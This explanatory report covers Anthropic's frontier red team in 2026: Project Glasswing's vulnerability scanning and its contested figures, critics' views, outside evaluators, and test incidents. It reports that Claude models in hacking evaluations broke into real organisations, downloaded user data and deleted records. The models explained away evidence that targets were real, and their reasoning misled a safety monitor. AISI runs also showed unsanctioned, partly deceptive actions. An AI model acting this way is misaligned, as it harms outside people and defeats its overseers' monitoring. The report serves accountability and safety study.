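In another 2026 advertisement, Anthropic sought a research scientist to study "emerging risks", which arise as society comes to depend on powerful models. The subjects include running a business, privacy, infrastructure and social relationships. One suggested project is to build a business that AI runs, then look for real AI-run businesses among Claude's users. Others would test whether models without safeguards could help someone control other people, and look for signs that movements based on social control are using models to grow. The work focuses "less on acute catastrophic risks" than the team's other work does.

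This is far from the team's original question about weapons. Some of it also overlaps with the societal impacts team's work, and the new researcher would work closely with that team. Anthropic has a reason for the overlap, since a group that knows how to attack a system may notice dangers that survey researchers would miss. But a team that studies both pandemics and social relationships needs a clear way to prioritize them, and Anthropic has not published one.

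### From hacking contests to Firefox

In its March 2025 progress report, Anthropic mentioned defence only in passing, as a possible second use for the simulated networks and tools it used to test attacks. The team spent much of that year entering Claude in hacking contests, where Claude often finished in the top quarter.

Contests allow a direct comparison with people, but their organisers plant the flaws. Looking for unknown flaws in software that people use is a more realistic test, and any flaws found can then be fixed. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the team put the model in a sandbox with open-source code to look for flaws. According to Axios, it found about 500 serious ones with little or no prompting.

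The work with Mozilla on Firefox shows how quickly this approach grew. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The two searches may have differed in length or in how much code they covered, so the better model may explain only part of the increase.

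### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April 2026. It kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix its flaws before attackers had comparable models. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that it also donated $4 million to open-source security.

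The project is company-wide, and Anthropic hasn't published how much of it the red team runs. The team's clearest contributions are the technical assessment of Mythos Preview, which Newton Cheng co-wrote, and the public record of flaws on the team's website. Graham has also spoken for the project. Revell reported in July that Graham said models can now hack devices and steal money, and that he linked the launch to those abilities.

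The early finds included a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and one in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed. Mythos Preview could also combine several flaws into one attack. In wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections for billions of devices, it found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used them to make a fake bank website look legitimate.

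By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. The same month, the US government ordered all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended, but there is no clear evidence that the red team took part in Anthropic's response.

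### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. The other 658, more than a third of those assessed, were either less serious or not flaws at all.

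From these results, Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws (62.4 per cent of 6,202 is about 3,870). This assumes that the unassessed flaws were like the assessed ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true figure could be lower.

The team's public dashboard tracks the reports and fixes that followed. Those figures come from the first dashboard in May and Anthropic's November update. The May count of possible flaws comes from the company's progress report on Glasswing.

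| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found in open-source software | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

(The top row isn't quite a like-for-like comparison, because the May figure counts only what Mythos Preview found and the November figure includes other Claude models.)

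Between those dates, Anthropic's total rose by about 149 reports a week, and known fixes rose by about 23 a week. The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one almost tripled.

In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low because most maintainers were still within the 90 days its policy allowed, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The 90-day limit no longer explains much, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Some of them probably didn't need one, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of those early reports without a human check.

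Overload is the more serious problem. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they already receive many worthless reports from AI tools. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies with paid programmers do better. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in its first three weeks.

Anthropic also has a backlog. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. The confirmed flaws include bugs that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Even after maintainers release a fix, users remain exposed until they install it.

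### What security experts made of the claims

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". (The column's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Stamos expected models that anyone can download to catch up at finding bugs within about six months, after which every ransomware gang could use them. His warning seems to have been about right, since by late November the red team had reported that GLM-5.3, another developer's model, was strong at building complete attacks without human help and had come out without meaningful safeguards.

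He was less sure whether defenders would catch up. They can eventually work through a huge but finite supply of flaws, but they may never catch up if each new model finds kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined.

The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier was much more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. That objection is fair, because outsiders can't check most of the claims until the flaws are public. But he gave no evidence for his claim about Mythos, as one of his readers pointed out, and some outside testers disagreed. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model able to complete both of its simulated attacks.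 XBOW, a company that tests web security, called it a "significant step up" from existing models.

The most detailed criticism came from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, nearly five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also reported 421 fixes on its dashboard but only 202 in its ledger of individual findings.

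Garrity doubted that over 90 per cent of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. He compared this with the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Stenberg received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings in one project can't establish the overall rate, especially in software as carefully checked as curl. Garrity still considered such tools "incredibly valuable".

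Together, these criticisms cast more doubt on Anthropic's headline numbers than on the value of the work. Claude exaggerates the severity of its findings, and the records are untidy, but maintainers have made hundreds of fixes, which would be hard to explain if the work were only publicity.

A separate worry is Anthropic's power. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, observed that a private company now had powerful ways into almost every piece of software people had heard of. Glasswing reduces that danger only as the flaws are fixed, and attackers have reason to steal Anthropic's list of those that remain.

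### Scanners, infrastructure and proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) said of Glasswing, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced a larger effort, the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which covers open-source software and critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

Anthropic also launched OSS Scanner for open-source software, which the red team lists among its own work. Projects that sign up get free, regular scans from Anthropic's strongest models. Because maintainers choose to take part, the reports should at least go to people who want them. The service also proposes fixes, though a volunteer still has to check each one.

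Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic, working with security companies, offers its models, engineers and threat research to the people who protect industrial equipment. Constantin (2026) cautioned in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

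Anthropic's public models block most hacking tasks, including legitimate ones that defenders need help with. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three levels of access for security professionals who qualify, with fewer blocks and the use of models such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

The team's work on proofs might eventually do more than scanning, which can't show that no flaws are left. A formal proof can show that a certain kind of failure is impossible for any input, for example that a program never writes outside the memory set aside for it. Many of the flaws on the dashboard are of this type. Anthropic reports that the team used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries in a few weeks. A computer can check each step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

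They do have to trust the statement Claude proved. A library can be safe in the way the proof describes and still have another kind of flaw, such as a mistake in deciding who may log in. Even so, proofs are useful while maintainers are scarce, because one proof can rule out a class of flaws that people would otherwise have to find and fix one at a time.

The team has also done recent work that is further from its old tests. It has explained the origins of a widely used cryptographic standard and made progress on cryptographic proofs about how language models are run. Such proofs might one day let a company show which model it had run without revealing the model, which would be useful if companies or governments ever needed to check that others were keeping an agreement about AI.

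### Where is biology now?

The term "national security", which replaced "biosecurity" in the list of the team's subjects, can still include biology. In 2025, Anthropic had already presented biosecurity on the team's blog as part of what the most advanced models meant for national security. The wider term also covers newer subjects, such as the team's 2026 tests of intelligence targeting and conventional weapons.

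Anthropic has continued its work on biology. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the company was still running large trials with people in November. It has not named the team that runs them. The red team may still do so under the heading of national security, or another group may have taken over some or all of the work. The 2026 job advertisements for cybersecurity, autonomy and emerging risks don't show which, because the red team may already have the biologists it needs.

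The change in the team's purpose is clearer. In March 2025, Anthropic presented the team's work mainly as a source of warning. In the 2026 advertisements, the goal is to understand what AI systems can do and to build "the defenses that matter", and the team's current mission statement gives defences the same prominence as evidence.

### Should a testing team build defences?

In cybersecurity, testing and repair are hard to separate. Older hacking tests no longer distinguish between the best models, so searching real software for flaws is one of the few ways left to measure progress. Once the team had found real flaws, it could hardly leave them unfixed. Warnings alone would also achieve little if other developers' models catch up within months. In biology, stopping at a warning makes more sense because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen.

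The team also learns things from building defences that it can't learn from tests. Glasswing showed that the main limit on security had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Officials need to know this, and the team would have had no reason to learn it if it had only measured Claude's hacking ability.

Defensive work, such as corresponding with maintainers, leaves the small team less time for testing, which has become harder. Judgements about new biological weapons now depend on long exercises and expert opinion, and Anthropic found in July that Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests. Some defensive work is also risky, because the team has to build hostile agents for its defensive agents to practise against.

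Anthropic has relieved the team of some of its work. It pays six outside firms to check flaws, and the Cyber Mission draws on engineers from across the company and from its partners. The new cybersecurity group, for which Anthropic began recruiting in July, might eventually separate from the red team altogether. This would fit the word "prototyping" in the mission statement, because the team would build the first version of a defence, show that it works, and let others run it.

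That division of labour is sensible only if the handover happens. A scanner needs maintenance for as long as projects rely on it, and one that also helps to sell Claude will attract more attention inside the company than a biology test that finds nothing. Anthropic has not published how the team divides its hours between testing and defence, so outsiders can't tell whether defence work has already taken time from testing.

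## Who checks the team's own testing?

Anthropic chooses the tests for its own models and decides what the results mean, and critics have objected to this for opposing reasons. Goldman reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Wall Street Journal that nobody has "a method of safely and effectively testing" such systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has warned that competition encourages motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to support the conclusion they want. Yann LeCun, then chief scientist of Meta's fundamental AI research lab, called the models of the time "dumber than a cat" and thought the catastrophic risks were overblown.

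Graham told Goldman that the team took the risks very seriously in order to "find the fastest path to mitigating risks". He was optimistic about AI's future but thought people couldn't go into it "blindly". This is a fair answer to LeCun, since measuring a danger is a good way to find out whether it is overblown, but it doesn't address Russell's doubt that the measurements work.

LeCun's comparison is less convincing now. By 2026 Claude was finding flaws in important software that maintainers thought worth fixing, and it had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. No AI-assisted catastrophe has followed, so he may still be right about the largest risks. Russell's doubt now looks stronger, because many older tests are no longer informative and some newer ones caused harm.

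Hobbhahn's warning fits a decision Anthropic made about Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company trained two versions of the model, one of which had practised on tasks that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version without that practice did slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. The results were not a clear warning, and Anthropic chose this version because employees found it much more usable, which made it more marketable. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

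### What outside testers can see

By September 2025, Anthropic had given AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to its classifiers, versions of its models with full safeguards and with none, and internal documents about known weaknesses. They could also see the scores that the classifiers gave to their attacks. One of those attacks was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many forbidden requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response because a patch would not have been enough.

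Most of that work checks the safeguards team. AISI's own hacking tests, such as those it ran on Claude Mythos Preview, are closer to the red team's subjects. AISI has also tested whether Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, behave as intended. A second set of results on the same model is valuable, but it doesn't show whether the red team designed and scored its own tests well.

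Contractors are more closely involved. Irregular, a hacking specialist formerly called Pattern Labs, builds test environments and helps run them. SecureBio supplied a virology test in 2025, and Anthropic also named it an independent evaluator in October 2026. These firms know the tests in detail, but they are partly checking work they contributed to.

METR does something different, which is to review Anthropic's arguments. Its first such review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR saw unredacted drafts but had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest. It has published four more reviews in 2026:

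| Published | Subject | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk was very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims were weak |
| May | Automated research, in the February risk report | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| October | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings, in the August risk report | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
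| November | Automated research, in the August risk report | The risk was low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

The reviews of automated research bear on the red team's work on autonomy. None of the four covers its biology or hacking tests.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) rejected the argument for a conclusion that suited the company. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again questioned the company's position on how far its models had advanced.

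But the terms of the October review were weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for the November review. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

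### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

The OpenAI models whose escape came to light on 21 July 2026 had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, saw signs of trouble, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and the public on 30 July.

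In each incident, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag challenge in an environment that Irregular had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environment was connected to the internet. Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of them before the disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

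The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. Four were runs of Claude Opus 4.7 against the same organisation, whose database held several hundred rows of real data. In September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The other two runs involved Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

#### The fourth incident and the wider search

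Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts showing that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems, in January 2026. The company found them in August, and only because it was gathering records for an outside review by METR.

It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including all of the frontier red team's and many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

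The result is reassuring, although a model was still judging transcripts that a similar model had written. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that a Claude-based monitor would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The big search did catch the Mythos 5 case, so it seems to have been less vulnerable to this problem.

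The January case also weakens part of METR's March review. METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. By then, an early version of the model had attacked a real organisation during a test, and nobody had noticed. METR was writing about public use, where safeguards apply, but the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence if serious ones can go undetected for months.

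#### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment one, meaning that the testers were more at fault than the models. It said the models had wrongly treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real.

By 9 September Anthropic had retracted much of this. It said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, or explaining away evidence that a target was real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

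The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the model pieces of information from its incident one at a time, without the history, and it judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly said that the system was real in about 1 per cent of its steps. A reminder of which systems were off limits made the model stop 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three steps earlier.

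The case in which the research model stopped its attack is also less encouraging than it seemed. When Anthropic replayed the run from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Newer models do better, but still not well. In a simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

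Anthropic attributes its early mistake to its rush to inform the public. That is plausible, and the company corrected itself in detail. But its first explanation was also more favorable to its product, and outsiders had no transcripts they could use to challenge it. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript.

#### What part did the red team play?

Anthropic published the July disclosure under the frontier red team's name but did not say who had run the evaluations. It published the September assessment under the heading of alignment research.

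Several details point to the red team. Anthropic traces this series of evaluations to February 2025, when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench, and the red team wrote the capability report on that model. Irregular, then under its old name, was one of the team's partners that year. Anthropic also listed the team's own transcripts separately in the wider search.

The red team therefore probably ran these evaluations or helped to set them up. But by 2026 another group may have been handling routine tests before release, with the red team only investigating and reporting what had gone wrong. If the red team did run the evaluations, it was investigating its own work in July, which is a good reason to want someone else to look.

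METR agreed to check the team's testing. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The work was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its October and November reviews are separate and cover the August risk report.

#### What Anthropic changed

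Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For those, it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment.

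Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest hacking tests to more strongly isolated systems, and paused some training for several weeks while it built similar protections for training.

Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

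- They should keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- They should check that each challenge has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- They should tell the model what it may and may not touch, as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still works if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
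- They should monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

These rules are sensible, and most take little effort to follow. It is surprising that they were not already in place, either on a team whose job was to anticipate what models might do on their own or among the colleagues who ran these tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing".

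### The separate incident at AISI

AISI had a separate incident from Anthropic's between 25 and 28 July, during a test AISI ran itself. It had deliberately given the models internet access, with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* gives the figures. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. But their severity was greater than the institute had anticipated, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports, and some of the behaviour looked deceptive.

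There is no sign that the red team took part in this test. The test is still relevant to Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents, because nobody had told the models that the internet was closed and Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders. It also shows that a government tester can make the same general kind of mistake as a company.

AISI and Anthropic later agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, whoever runs the test.

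### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

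Evaluators who read only a finished report can't tell which results the company left out. Evaluators inside the company can watch a model during training and talk to the people who test it, so they could, in principle, see how the red team chooses its tests and what it does with dull results. Anthropic has not said whether they will examine the red team in particular.

Accenture, a consulting company, will also embed evaluators, led by its AI business Faculty. Their work will include red teaming, so it may overlap with the frontier red team's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. There are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

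Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator with a large contract to lose has a reason to be gentle. Financial auditors face the same problem, but they work under legal rules on independence that don't yet exist for AI evaluators.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't do the job either. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

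The last objection is the most serious. METR has published critical reviews despite its social ties, and it can hire more staff. But it can't order Anthropic to delay a model or repeat a test, and it has access only as long as the company consents. A government regulator could have both powers, but it would need experts who understand the models. AISI's July incident suggests that expertise alone doesn't prevent accidents.

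Using more outside testers also creates more places where something can go wrong. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. METR had also done a first scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any model had hacked an outside organisation.
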